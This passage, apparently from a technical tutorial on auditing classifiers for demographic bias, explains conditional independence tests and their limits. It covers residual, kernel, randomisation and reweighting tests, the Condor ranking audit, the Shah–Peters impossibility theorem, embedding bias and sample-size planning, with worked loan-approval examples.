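*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) presents a test that uses prediction instead of strata. The auditor first codes approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and group a as 1 and group b as 0. The test then has four steps.

1. Predict each person's output from L, using any method that predicts well, and subtract the prediction from the actual output. The remainder is the output residual.
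2. Predict group membership from L in the same way, and subtract to get the group residual.
3. Multiply each person's two residuals to get a product, R.
4. Average the products and standardise:

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If conditional independence holds, T is approximately standard normal, so the auditor rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

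In the altered loan data, 24% of all low earners get approval and 36% of low earners belong to group a. An approved low earner from group a therefore has residuals of 0.76 and 0.64, with a product of 0.49. Over all 2,000 applicants, the products average 0.0127 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so T is 2.8 and the p-value is 0.005. This is close to the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel result because, when L is a set of strata and the predictions are the averages in each stratum, the products add up to exactly the same 25.5.

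The method needs only reasonably good predictions, because the errors in the two sets of predictions multiply. Suppose predicted approval rates and predicted group shares both typically miss the truth by 5 percentage points. These errors can shift the average product by at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, compared with a standard error of 0.0045 in the loan example. If the auditor adjusted only the decisions for income and compared them with unadjusted group labels, errors of 5 points could shift the average product by as much as 0.025. Formally, Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n.

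Shah and Peters test only whether the product of the two residuals is zero on average. Some older methods instead check that the two sets of residuals are fully independent, but the original, fair lender would fail that check. Its output residuals are 0.7 and −0.3 among low earners, and 0.2 and −0.8 among high earners. The group residuals also take different values at each income level. Either residual therefore reveals a person's income, so each carries information about the other, even though the lender treats both groups alike.

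This average has a simple meaning when there are two groups. Let π(l) be group a's share of the people with covariates l, and let gap(l) be a's approval rate minus b's. The average product at l is the covariance between group and output:

π(l) × p_a(l) − π(l) × [π(l) × p_a(l) + (1 − π(l)) × p_b(l)] = π(l) × [1 − π(l)] × gap(l),

where p_a(l) and p_b(l) are the approval rates. The test thus measures an average gap that gives most weight to values of L where the groups are evenly mixed. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 where each group makes up half, but only about 0.05 where one of them makes up 5%. A severe disparity against a small minority within some income range may hardly register.

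For scores, the gap is a difference between averages, so the test misses a disparity in which group a's low earners all score 600 while half of group b's score 500 and half score 700. Shah and Peters' version for several outputs at once can address this. The auditor turns the score into a series of yes-or-no outputs, such as "above 550" and "above 650", calculates T for each, and keeps the largest in absolute value. The largest of several statistics exceeds 1.96 by chance more than 5% of the time, so the auditor simulates how large it would usually be if there were no disparity.

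### Repairing the cancellation

Opposite gaps also cancel in the residual test. For the lender with a 20-point gap in favour of group a among high earners and a 20-point gap in favour of b among low earners, the average product is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for high earners and −0.05 for low earners. There are equally many people at each income level, so T is zero.

Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021), in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, multiply each person's product by a weight that depends on L. With a weight of +1 for high earners and −1 for low earners, both income levels contribute +0.05. The auditor doesn't know in advance where the gaps change direction, so one version of the test uses part of the sample, say 30%, to predict the products from L. It then takes the sign of the prediction as the weight and calculates T from the other 70%. For our lender, that leaves 280 of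 the 400 applicants, and if they have the same makeup as the full group, T would be about 3.7.

The weights should come from different people than those in the test. If an auditor chose the signs and ran the test on the same data, random fluctuations could become positive contributions, and a fair classifier might then fail.

Another version uses several weight functions chosen beforehand and combines the results. It needs no split but can miss a pattern that none of its weights resembles. Both versions usually have less power than the plain test when all the gaps are in the same direction. But Scheidegger and colleagues show that for two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the version with learned weights can detect any violation of conditional independence if the sample is large enough and the predictions are good enough. In this case, the covariance at any l is zero only if the approval rates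 match.

That no longer holds when the protected attribute is continuous. Suppose a lender favours middle-aged applicants over both the young and the old. Approval then rises with age and falls again, so the covariance between the two may be zero at every income, and no weight on income can help. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, deal with this by learning a function of A and L together. On half the data, the auditor predicts the output with and without the protected attribute, and takes the difference:

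h(A, L) = E(Ŷ | A, L) − E(Ŷ | L).

The auditor splits the data in half and uses one half to estimate a function h, which is how much better or worse people of a given age (A) do than others with the same income (L). On the other half, the auditor subtracts from h the part that L predicts, multiplies the remainder by the output residuals (the output minus its prediction from L), then averages the products and standardises the result. Dividing h by the variance of the output given A and L gives the test the most power. The result depends somewhat on the random split, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend a variant that reduces this randomness.

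For two groups, h equals the group residual times gap(l). The projected test is then much like a weighted residual test that uses the size of each gap as well as its sign.

A more obvious procedure is to compare the prediction error of a model that includes A with that of a model that doesn't. To get a statistic with a known distribution, some researchers measure the two errors on different people, which loses a lot of statistical power. In the altered loan data, knowing an applicant's group lowers the mean squared error from 0.171 to 0.170. If the auditor measured each error on a separate 1,000 applicants, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.010, roughly eight times the improvement. The projected test doesn't have to detect a small difference between two large, noisy quantities.

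Like the plain residual test, it compares averages only, which is enough for yes-or-no decisions but not for scores.

### Kernel tests

An auditor can compare whole distributions by looking at pairs of people. Suppose two applicants have more similar scores than their incomes would suggest. If the classifier is fair given income, this pair should be no more likely than other pairs to belong to the same group. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) introduced the kernel conditional independence test, or KCI, which uses a statistic based on this idea.

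A kernel is a formula for how alike two values are. The usual choice for numbers is

k(u, v) = exp[−(u − v)² / (2σ²)],

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width, σ, determines how fast it falls. With a width of 50, scores of 600 and 610 have a similarity of 0.98, while 600 and 700 have a similarity of 0.14. For categories such as race, a kernel can simply give a higher value to people in the same category than to people in different ones.

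The auditor makes a table of similarities between all pairs of people for the outputs, another for the protected attribute and a third for L. The auditor then removes from the first two tables whatever L predicts. Zhang and colleagues do this with ridge regression, which predicts a person's values from those of people with similar L and includes a small penalty, ε, to limit how much the predictions fit noise. If K_L is the centred table for L and I is the identity matrix, the auditor multiplies each of the first two tables on both sides by ε(K_L + εI)⁻¹.

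What remains is similarity that L doesn't explain. The statistic averages its product over all pairs of different people. In the form given by He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, it is

KCI = Σ k_L(i, j) × ã(i, j) × ỹ(i, j) / [n(n − 1)],

where ã and ỹ are the unexplained similarities in group and output, and k_L is the similarity in L. Even when conditional independence holds, the statistic does not follow a normal distribution. Multiplied by n, it behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables, so the auditor estimates the weights from the tables and simulates the sum many times to get a p-value.

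The factor k_L prevents cancellation. If the auditor measured similarity in group and output by plain multiplication, ã × ỹ for two people would be the product of their R values from the residual test. For the lender with opposite gaps, this product averages +0.0025 for two people at the same income level and −0.0025 for a high earner and a low earner. If k_L is 1 for every pair, the total is zero again. If k_L is 1 for people at the same income level and 0 otherwise, only the pairs that average +0.0025 contribute to the total.

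So a kernel test is sensitive to the width the auditor chooses for L. If the width is so large that high and low earners count as alike, opposite gaps cancel as before. If it is very small, too few pairs contribute. Earlier work neglected this choice, according to He and colleagues, who propose choosing the kernel for L to increase power but warn that this can produce more false rejections. They also show that the residual test is nearly a special case of KCI with very simple kernels.

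With kernels like the one above, KCI can in principle detect any departure from conditional independence, including the scores of 500 and 700 that average 600. However, the size of each table grows with the square of the number of people, reaching four million entries for 2,000 applicants. The time for the standard calculation grows with the cube, so twice as many applicants take about eight times as long.

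### Redrawing the protected attribute

Permutation within strata needs several people with the same covariates. Conditional randomisation extends the idea to covariates of any kind by using a model. The auditor

1. calculates some measure of disparity from the real data;
2. fits a model of the protected attribute given L, for example one that gives a person earning $41,300 a 38% chance of belonging to group a;
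3. draws a new group label for everyone from the model, leaving covariates and outputs unchanged, and recalculates the measure;
4. repeats the third step perhaps 1,000 times, and obtains the p-value as in a permutation test.

The redrawn labels depend on L but have no other connection with the outputs, so computing the measure with them gives the values to expect when conditional independence holds.

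The measure does not need to adjust for L. Suppose the auditor uses the raw gap in approval rates. For the original, fair lender, this gap is 15 points. The redrawn labels preserve the relation between group and income, so they also produce gaps of around 15 points, and the real gap is typical of them. For the altered lender, the raw gap is 22 points, while the redrawn gaps centre on 17 and reach 22 in only about 1% of draws.

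If the model of A given L is correct, the false rejection rate is exact at any sample size, however complicated the classifier. Statisticians call this the "model-X" setting. It suits an audit when good data on the covariates of each group exist elsewhere, since the auditor can then fit the model to many more people than the audit covers. But if the model ignored income and gave everyone an even chance of belonging to group a, the redrawn gaps would centre on zero, and the fair lender would fail the test because of its 15-point gap.

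The choice of measure determines which disparities the test can find. With the raw gap, the test misses gaps that run in opposite directions in different income bands and cancel out, as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does. An auditor can instead use the KCI statistic or the largest gap in any income band, but would have to compute it 1,000 times.

### Samples of fixed size

Most of these tests assume random group sizes, and Lee and colleagues show that the tests can go wrong when the auditor fixes the sizes in advance. Suppose someone simplifies the residual test by multiplying the group residual by the raw output, without subtracting a prediction from the output. In a random sample of 2,000 from two equal groups, the number from group a has a standard deviation of about 22, and this variation adds to the spread of the statistic. An audit with exactly 1,000 people from each group lacks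 this variation, so the statistic's spread differs from what the theory for random samples predicts, and the false rejection rate may be wrong.

The full residual test doesn't have this problem, at least when the true predictions are known, because subtracting both predictions removes the effect of the group sizes. For other tests the auditor would have to prove the same thing case by case. Lee and colleagues' Algorithm 1 avoids the proof by recreating a random sample:

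1. Choose a total slightly smaller than the number of people available. With the setting from their experiments, an auditor with 1,000 people from each group would use 1,892.
2. Draw the number from group a at random, as if tossing a fair coin 1,892 times. The result will usually be within about 40 of 946.
3. If this requires more than 1,000 people from either group, stop and report no disparity. In the example this happens about 1% of the time.
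4. Otherwise take the required number from each group, mix them in random order, and run any conditional independence test.

When the groups differ in size, the coin in the second step is biased to match. Stopping early can make the test miss a disparity but cannot cause a false detection. The number of people discarded, 108 here, grows roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the loss matters little in a large audit. The algorithm does not correct weaknesses in the test the auditor uses with it, so a residual test that misses opposite gaps will still miss them.

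### Reweighting one group

Lee and colleagues' other approach makes the groups comparable before testing. It uses the density ratio, which measures how much more common a value of L is in group a than in group b:

r(l) = P(L = l | A = a) / P(L = l | A = b).

Weighting each member of group b by r(l) gives group b the same covariate distribution as group a. The two groups then have the same joint distribution of L and Ŷ exactly when conditional independence holds, so the test can compare these joint distributions without conditioning on L.

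In the loan example, high earners make up 60% of group a and 30% of group b, a ratio of 2. For low earners the ratio is 40/70, or 0.57. Weighted by these ratios, group b's approvals at the original lender are 240 × 2 + 210 × 0.57 = 600 out of 1,000, the same as group a's. At the altered lender they are 240 × 2 + 140 × 0.57 = 560, which leaves a gap of 4 percentage points.

Comparing only the reweighted approval rates would let opposite gaps cancel once more, so Lee and colleagues compare L and Ŷ jointly. One way is to train a second classifier, which might be called a detector, to guess from a person's covariates and output which group they belong to. After reweighting, the covariates alone are no help, so if conditional independence holds the detector does no better than chance. On m new people from each group, the statistic is

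√m × (share of a identified correctly + weighted share of b identified correctly − 1) / √(s_a² + s_b²),

where s_a² and s_b² are the sample variances of the individual results in each group. The auditor reports a disparity at the 5% level if this exceeds 1.64, since only better-than-chance detection counts as evidence. At the altered lender, even a perfect detector would be right only 52% of the time. At the lender with opposite gaps it would be right 60% of the time.

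The other way uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares similarities within groups with similarities between them. Taking k as the similarity of two people in both covariates and output,

MMD² = average k within a + weighted average k within b − 2 × weighted average k between a and b.

Each member of group b has weight r(l), and each pair from group b is weighted by the product of its members' weights. If the groups match after reweighting, people resemble members of the other group as much as their own, and MMD² is zero. With a crude kernel that equals 1 for two people with the same income level and decision and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the groups' shares in the four combinations of income level and decision. This gives 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032 for the altered lender and 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 for the lender with opposite gaps.

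The auditor can average the similarities within many small blocks of people or use all pairs at once. Averaging within blocks gives a statistic with a normal distribution. Using all pairs extracts more information, but the p-value must then be found by simulation. Lee and colleagues run this simulation by multiplying people's contributions by random numbers.

Both methods need a good estimate of r(l), made using data from people who are not in the test. Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data for the estimate in each round of their experiments, and rotated the split to use the data more efficiently. Both methods also depend heavily on overlap between the groups' covariates. If some covariate values are 50 times as common in group a as in group b, a single member of group b who has them counts as 50 people, and the result may depend on the decision about that one person.

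The direction of the reweighting also affects which disparities stand out. The altered lender has a 10-point gap among low earners. Reweighting group b to match group a's incomes produces an overall gap of 4 points, because only 40% of group a are low earners. Reweighting group a to match group b's incomes would produce a gap of 7 points. An auditor mainly concerned with how group b fares would do better to use group b's incomes as the standard.

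### Condor, an audit of rankings

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these techniques in a tool called Condor. Condor is for an auditor who has a ranked list, such as job applicants from best to worst, and the attributes of the people on it, but can't see the underlying scores or submit test cases.

Like KCI, Condor starts with tables of how similar people are in rank, protected attributes and L, and uses ridge regression to remove what L predicts. It then converts the remaining similarities into distances and calculates their distance correlation, which is high when people who are far apart in rank also tend to differ in their protected attributes. The result lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 in large samples if conditional independence holds. Its size depends on the dataset, so a score of 0.1 may mean different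 things for different rankings. Condor therefore obtains a p-value by conditional randomisation with 1,000 redraws.

Randomisation suits rankings particularly well. One person can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so positions are not independent, which violates the usual assumption behind normal approximations. This dependence does not invalidate a randomisation test, because the auditor holds the ranking fixed and redraws only the protected attributes.

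Ferrara and colleagues first tested Condor on artificial data for 1,000 people, with two adjustable parameters. One, β, is the weight of the protected attributes in the ranking score. The other, γ, controls the covariates:

L = γ × (unrelated factors) + (1 − γ) × (protected attributes) + noise.

Under this formula, L is unrelated to A when γ is 1 and is A plus noise when γ is 0, although γ has the opposite meaning in the paper's discussion of its results. At every value of γ, Condor detected no disparity when β was zero and generally detected one when β was positive. Partial distance correlation, an older method that adjusts for L without ridge regression, rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

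They then combined constructed rankings with real people's attributes from COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 American defendants, and Adult, which has census records of 48,842 people. For each dataset, they predicted the recorded outcome (reoffending or high income) once from the covariates and once from the protected attributes, and mixed the two predictions with weight β. As β rose, Condor, KCI and partial distance correlation all gave stronger evidence of a disparity.

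The methods gave different results on a control in which random noise replaced the protected attributes. The ranking is independent of this noise, so any rejection is a false positive. Condor gave high p-values at every β in both datasets, while KCI and partial distance correlation rejected conditional independence.

This is a serious failure for KCI as an auditor would ordinarily run it, but weaker evidence for Condor than it may appear. Conditional randomisation requires a model of the protected attribute given L, which is trivial when the attribute is pure noise. Race and sex are related to the covariates, so the auditor has to estimate the model, and errors in the estimate can cause false rejections. Condor also differs from KCI in both its statistic and how it obtains the p-value, so KCI's statistic might have passed the control too if its p-value had come from randomisation.

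Ferrara and colleagues pair Condor with an unconditional test of whether the ranking depends on A, and interpret each combination of results causally.

| | No dependence given L | Dependence given L |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence overall | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| Dependence overall | Indirect influence, through L | Direct influence |

The table relies on the assumptions that L affects the ranking, that the ranking doesn't affect L, and that nothing causes A. It also requires the auditor to see every input the ranker uses. If a ranker uses postcode and the auditor has no record of it, the ranking may depend on race given the recorded covariates, and an auditor following the table would call this direct influence even though the ranker never used race. If the auditor includes postcode in L, the same rule counts as indirect influence. That finding doesn't show whether using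 postcode is justified.

The "impossible" combination can occur. The hypothetical lender approves half of men and half of women, so its decisions show no dependence on sex overall. They show clear dependence given income, because the lender favours men by 20 percentage points at every income level. Ferrara and colleagues' proof leaves out such cancellations, so an auditor who gets this result should not dismiss it as an error.

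In the constructed COMPAS rankings, no method detected any influence when β was below 0.5. The paper counts this as correct, but a ranking with a β of 0.4 does use the protected attributes, so a pass here means only that their influence was too small to detect. Race and sex alone may predict reoffending so weakly that even a 40% weight moves few people.

Finally, Ferrara and colleagues applied Condor to five real datasets, treating the recorded outcome as the ranking. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but Condor classified race in the Adult data as having direct influence. The outcome in Adult is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. No single ranker produced that outcome, and employers set pay using information that census records lack. The dependence on race that Condor found could therefore have come through any of the inputs the auditor doesn't see.

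## Why do the tests give wrong answers?

When Ferrara and colleagues replaced race and sex with random noise, the kernel test KCI still indicated that the rankings depended on the noise. One cause of such errors is that when the legitimate covariates L are continuous, no test can both limit false rejections for every possible population and detect disparities. Another is that most tests have to estimate how group membership and output depend on L, and these estimates are often poor, especially when the groups are very different.

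### The impossibility theorem

Shah and Peters proved the theorem behind the first cause. Take any sample size and any false rejection rate α, such as 5%. Suppose a test keeps its false rejection rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which Ŷ ⊥ A | L. Then for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence fails, however badly,

P(the test reports a disparity) ≤ α.

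An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a disparity in 5% of audits at random. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does assuming that every variable stays within fixed limits. The theorem also rules out a test that has power and whose worst false rejection rate only approaches 5% as the sample grows. A test's false rejection rate can still approach 5% for each distribution taken separately, but at any given sample size the rate may be far from 5% for some distribution.

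Tests of demographic parity don't have this problem, because an auditor can shuffle the group labels among all applicants and get an exact p-value.

He et al. illustrate the difficulty with a random number C and two other variables, each equal to the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1. These two variables have a correlation of about 0.89 and seem unrelated to C. But if you know C exactly, you also know its thirtieth digit, so neither variable helps you predict the other. They are therefore conditionally independent given C, yet almost any test would report that they are conditionally dependent.

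The same trick can hide a real disparity. The altered lender approves 30% of group a's low earners and 20% of group b's. Imagine a second population with the same people and decisions, except that the thirtieth decimal digit of each person's income is 1 if the lender approved them and 0 if it did not. Income now determines the decision, so group membership adds no information and conditional independence holds. A test that doesn't use that digit can't distinguish the two populations, so if it rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time in the second, it also rejects at most 5% of the time in the first, where the disparity is real. Another test could use the thirtieth digit, but the decision could be hidden in the thirty-first instead, and every test is insensitive to some such change.

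Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, give a simpler proof based on this idea. They divide the range of L into short intervals, and each interval into slots, one for every combination of values of the other two variables. They then move each person's L to the slot in the same interval that matches that person's combination. No value of L changes by more than the width of an interval, which can be as small as one likes, but L now determines the other two variables. Those variables are therefore independent given L, so any population has a conditionally independent one arbitrarily close to it.

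Lee and colleagues extended the theorem to cases where the auditor fixes the number of people from each group in advance. Their version assumes a continuous output, such as a score, but many audits concern approvals and rejections. A corollary by Neykov and colleagues covers yes-or-no decisions and two groups if L is continuous, but it assumes random group sizes.

The two results can be combined. To extend the theorem from random group sizes to fixed ones, Lee and colleagues imagine an auditor who draws a random sample so large that it almost certainly contains at least 1,000 people from each group. The auditor keeps the first 1,000 of each and runs the fixed-size test on them. If the fixed-size test had more than 5% power, this procedure would too, which would contradict the theorem for random samples. This step doesn't require a continuous output, so the impossibility also holds for approvals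 in two samples of fixed size.

### Assumptions that make testing possible

Any useful test with continuous covariates therefore relies on an assumption about the population. Chen, Hore and Barber list the usual ones in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026). The analyst may assume a parametric model, know or accurately estimate the distribution of one variable given L, restrict the shape of a relationship (for example, by assuming that approval never becomes less likely as income rises), or assume that the relationships are smooth.

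Discrete covariates avoid the theorem, since an auditor can shuffle labels among people with identical values. But recording income in whole dollars doesn't help much. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the difficulty depends on how often the same value of L recurs in the sample, not on whether L is formally continuous. Ten unrelated covariates, each with ten equally common levels, have 10 billion possible combinations. Among 2,000 applicants, the chance that at least one pair matches on all ten is about 1 in 5,000.

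The theorem also doesn't apply if the auditor knows how group membership depends on L, which is what conditional randomisation assumes. He et al. proved a related result for KCI. If the auditor knows exactly what L predicts about both the group and the output, a simple cut-off for the statistic limits false rejections at every sample size, and the test will detect any disparity in a large enough sample. The cut-off is far too cautious for practical use. With 2,000 people and kernels that never exceed 1, it is about 1.24, but the true value of the statistic cannot exceed 1. Still, the result shows that the whole difficulty lies in estimating those predictions.

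Smoothness is the assumption that people with similar covariates have similar chances. For a yes-or-no decision and a single covariate, it requires that

|P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l) − P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l′)| ≤ K × |l − l′|

for some constant K, and the same for group a's share of the people at l and l′. A decision hidden in the thirtieth digit violates this condition, because the approval rate would jump between 0 and 1 over a minute change in income. Under smoothness an auditor can treat people with nearly equal incomes as if their incomes were equal. Neykov and colleagues proved that testing then becomes possible, although the smallest disparity that a test can reliably detect shrinks only in proportion to n^(−2/5).

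Classifiers often break this assumption because many use cut-offs. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $30,000 and rejects everyone else. An auditor compares 100 people from each group who earn between $25,000 and $35,000. Of these, 60 in group a and 40 in group b earn more than $30,000, so the approval rates are 60% and 40%, and the difference has a p-value of 0.005. The audit reports a disparity even though the lender treats people with the same income alike.

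With only 20 people from each group and the same approval rates, the p-value would be about 0.2 and the lender would pass. Kim and colleagues found more generally that a larger sample can make false rejections harder to control, because the test becomes sensitive to differences within each band. They also constructed a case in which the false rejection rate gets arbitrarily close to 100%. Narrower bands reduce the problem but leave fewer people to compare in each. One of their remedies is to shuffle labels within narrow bands while calculating the disparity over wider ones.

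Chen and colleagues use the narrowest possible bands by sorting people by the covariate, pairing neighbours and shuffling only within pairs. At most one pair can straddle the $30,000 cut-off, so the fair lender would almost always pass. The method can still find a real disparity. The altered lender's 1,100 low earners make 550 pairs, but a pair is informative only if it has one member from each group and the lender approved exactly one of them. On average there would be about 97 such pairs, with group a's member approved in 61 and group b's in 36. These counts give a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.0002 when the auditor compares all the low earners at once. Chen and colleagues proved that, under smoothness, using pairs reduces power by at most a constant factor.

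Pairing works well with one covariate, but with ten, even the nearest neighbour may be a poor match. If 2,000 people are spread evenly over the possible values of ten covariates, a box that contains one person on average must span about 47% of the range of each covariate. One neighbour in a pair could then have a low income and the other a middling one.

### Errors in the predictions

He et al. doubt that hidden digits explain why tests fail so often in practice. They attribute the false rejections of KCI and the residual test to errors in predicting A and Ŷ from L.

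In the residual test, suppose the auditor's predicted approval rate at l is too low by e(l), and the predicted share of group a is too low by d(l). If conditional independence holds, the average product of the residuals should be zero. Instead it is

average of e(l) × d(l).

Errors in the two predictions are harmless if they are unrelated, but they are often related. Many prediction methods flatten curves slightly to avoid fitting noise. If approval rates and group a's share both rise with income, the flattened predictions are too low for both at high incomes and too high for both at low incomes. The product of the two errors is therefore positive at both ends, and the test indicates that the lender favours group a even if it doesn't.

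More data make this worse unless the predictions also improve. If both predictions in the loan example were always off by 5 percentage points in the same direction, the false rejection rate would be about 9% for 2,000 applicants, 42% for 20,000 and almost 100% for 200,000. KCI behaves similarly because its statistic settles at a positive value while the rejection cut-off falls in proportion to 1/n. Fitting the predictions on separate data does not solve the problem, because two smooth predictions from the same covariates can still be wrong in the same places.

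He and colleagues ran simulations with three covariates, using 200 people to fit the predictions and another 200 for the test. When both tested variables depended on the same covariate, KCI rejected a true null hypothesis 21% of the time instead of 5%. When they depended on different covariates, it did so 10% of the time. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so the 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points, but the 21% is clearly too high. Audits usually resemble the first case, because covariates such as income differ between groups and also affect approvals.

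The choice of kernel for L can add to the problem. To stop opposite gaps from cancelling, He and colleagues choose the kernel width that makes the statistic largest relative to its noise. This increases power when there is a disparity, but when there isn't one, it may select the width at which prediction errors look most like a disparity. In a simulation with one covariate and 200 people used to fit the predictions, the false rejection rate rose sharply at some widths, which were ones the procedure tended to choose. With 1,000 people, the rate stayed under control at every width. In the simulation where both variables depended on the same covariate, however, choosing the width for power slightly reduced false rejections, probably because it removed the influence of the two irrelevant covariates.

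They also reran an experiment that tested whether one region of a face helps predict age when the rest of the photo is known. With a neural network that had already learned from other images, the p-values stayed above 5%. When they trained the same network from scratch, it predicted age less accurately and the p-values fell for every region. Nobody knows the correct answer for each region, but it can't depend on how well the network was trained.

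The theory behind KCI also doesn't establish that its p-values remain correct when predictions are estimated. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the test, only sketched a proof, and they now agree that the sketch has a gap, according to He and colleagues.

### When a covariate is a text or an image

An auditor of hiring software may want to compare people with equivalent CVs. No two CVs are the same, so the auditor would normally replace each with an embedding, a list of numbers with which a neural network represents text or images. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) shows that this substitution can break conditional independence. A classifier that is fair given the CV will appear unfair given the embedding if it responds to a detail that differs between the groups and that the embedding omits. The false rejection rate can then approach 100%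 in large samples. This is omitted-variable bias, even though the auditor has the omitted information in the CVs. Embedding the classifier's output instead of the CV may reduce the test's power but does not cause false rejections.

For the residual test, Thams and Lundborg derived the exact size of the bias. If conditional independence holds given the full text, the correlation that remains between the residuals after conditioning on the embedding is

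|λ| × √(R²_A × R²_Ŷ).

R²_A is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that the full text would explain, and R²_Ŷ is the same share for the output. λ is the correlation between what the embedding misses about the group and what it misses about the output. The bias is zero if the embedding misses nothing about the group, if it misses nothing about the output, or if what it misses about the two is uncorrelated.

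One experiment measured the bias in a case with a known answer. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote a reader's comment on each of 3,000 online posts and, in a separate call, a summary of the post. Because the calls were separate, the two texts are independent given the post. The sentiment scores of the comments and summaries had a correlation of 0.52, because both reflected the post. Conditioning on the post should have reduced this to zero, but conditioning on embeddings of the post from two standard encoders left correlations of 0.22 and 0.23. The language model's own internal representation of the post did no better, and the test wrongly reported dependence with every embedding tried. Some of the remaining correlation may be due to the regressions, which were fitted on only 3,000 posts and may not have extracted all the information in the embeddings.

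Thams and Lundborg propose a test that allows for a stated amount of bias. An auditor might assume that predicting the classifier's score from the embedding instead of the full CV raises the mean squared error by at most 10%, and that the same is true of predicting group membership. The false correlation then cannot exceed 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. If the auditor found a correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, the ordinary p-value would be below one in 100 million, but allowing for the possible bias would raise it to about 0.07.

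The data cannot confirm the assumed limit, and the test's result depends heavily on it. In the experiment with generated texts, setting the limit at half of √(R²_A × R²_Ŷ) produced almost as many false rejections as making no allowance. Setting it at the full value produced none, but the test then detected only the strongest real dependence.

If the hiring software reads only an embedding of the CV, an auditor who conditions on that same embedding misses nothing that affects the output. But the auditor is then conditioning on every input, so any classifier that does not receive the protected attribute will pass.

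### When the groups differ a lot

Lee and colleagues compared many tests on simulated data with ten covariates. In one scenario, the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation in four of the covariates, enough to guess a person's group correctly from the covariates 84% of the time. The output depends on the same four covariates plus noise with occasional extreme values. To create a disparity, the researchers added 0.5 to every output in one group. They ran each test 500 times at the 5% level.

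In this version the density ratio is unbounded, so there is no limit to how much more common some covariate values can be in one group than in the other. In an easier version, Lee and colleagues kept every covariate within half a standard deviation of zero, so no combination of covariate values is more than about nine times as common in one group as in the other. The table includes RCIT, a faster approximation to KCI.

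| Test | False rejections, n = 200, unbounded ratio | Power, n = 2,000, unbounded ratio | False rejections, n = 200, bounded ratio | Power, n = 2,000, bounded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test (generalised covariance measure) | 4% | 70% | 5% | 93% |
| Projected residual test | 11% | 12% | 5% | 100% |
| RCIT | 17% | 61% | 14% | 96% |
| Reweighting with a detector | 5% | 9% | 22% | 99% |
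| Reweighting with MMD, all pairs | 9% | 9% | 7% | 100% |

With a bounded ratio and 2,000 people, all five tests nearly always found the disparity, but with an unbounded ratio, three of them missed it about nine times in ten. MMD reported a disparity in 9% of the runs that had one and in 7% of those that did not, so its result was almost uninformative. The projected test became extremely conservative and rejected a true null hypothesis only 0.4% of the time at n = 2,000. A negative result from any of these three tests would therefore be very weak evidence that there was no disparity.

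The reweighting tests did badly even though the model used to estimate the density ratio had the correct form. A model of the wrong form can also cause false rejections. In superconductor data with 81 covariates, several reweighting tests, particularly those that use a detector, rejected a true null hypothesis too often when a linear model supplied the weights. A more flexible model reduced these false rejections considerably.

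Small samples caused the opposite error, rejection of a true null hypothesis. At n = 200, RCIT made this error 17% of the time with an unbounded ratio, and the detector made it 22% of the time with a bounded ratio. At n = 2,000, these rates had fallen to about 5% for RCIT and 6% for the detector.

The plain residual test did best in the harder version partly because the disparity was the same for everyone, and the test detects that kind most easily. It lost power in another scenario, where the outputs were much noisier and the disparity took a different form. No test was best in all three of Lee and colleagues' scenarios.

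The scenario is also easier than most audits, which affects the false rejection rates. Of the four covariates that differ between the groups, two raise one group's outputs and two lower them by the same amount, so the groups have the same average output when there is no disparity. Errors in predicting the group therefore have little tendency to correlate with errors in predicting the output. In a loan audit they probably would correlate, because the group with higher incomes also gets more approvals. The residual test's false rejection rate may therefore be higher in lending than the 4% in this scenario.

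Auditors can't avoid these conditions by choosing easier cases, because the tests are least reliable where the raw gap in approval rates is most misleading. If incomes had the same distribution in both groups, income could not account for a difference in overall approval rates, and the raw gap would fairly summarize how the lender treated the two groups. When the distributions differ, auditors need to condition on income. The more they differ, the fewer comparable people there are and the more a test depends on its predictions.

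An auditor can check for false rejections before relying on a test by keeping the real covariates and group labels, replacing the real outputs with outputs simulated from L alone, and running the test several hundred times. If the test reports a disparity in 20% of these runs, a p-value below 5% on the real outputs is weak evidence of a disparity. The simulation should use a different kind of model from the one inside the test, and should include sharp cut-offs if the classifier may have them. Otherwise the model inside the test will predict the simulated outputs more easily than the real ones, and the check will understate the test's false rejection rate.

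## How many people must an audit cover?

Even a test with correct p-values can miss a real gap if the audit covers too few people. Before collecting data, an auditor can estimate how many people are needed by choosing a false rejection rate, a power and the smallest gap worth detecting.

### One comparison

Suppose a lender approves 50% of group a and 45% of group b. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed from each group:

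n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_a(1 − p_a) + p_b(1 − p_b)] / (p_a − p_b)².

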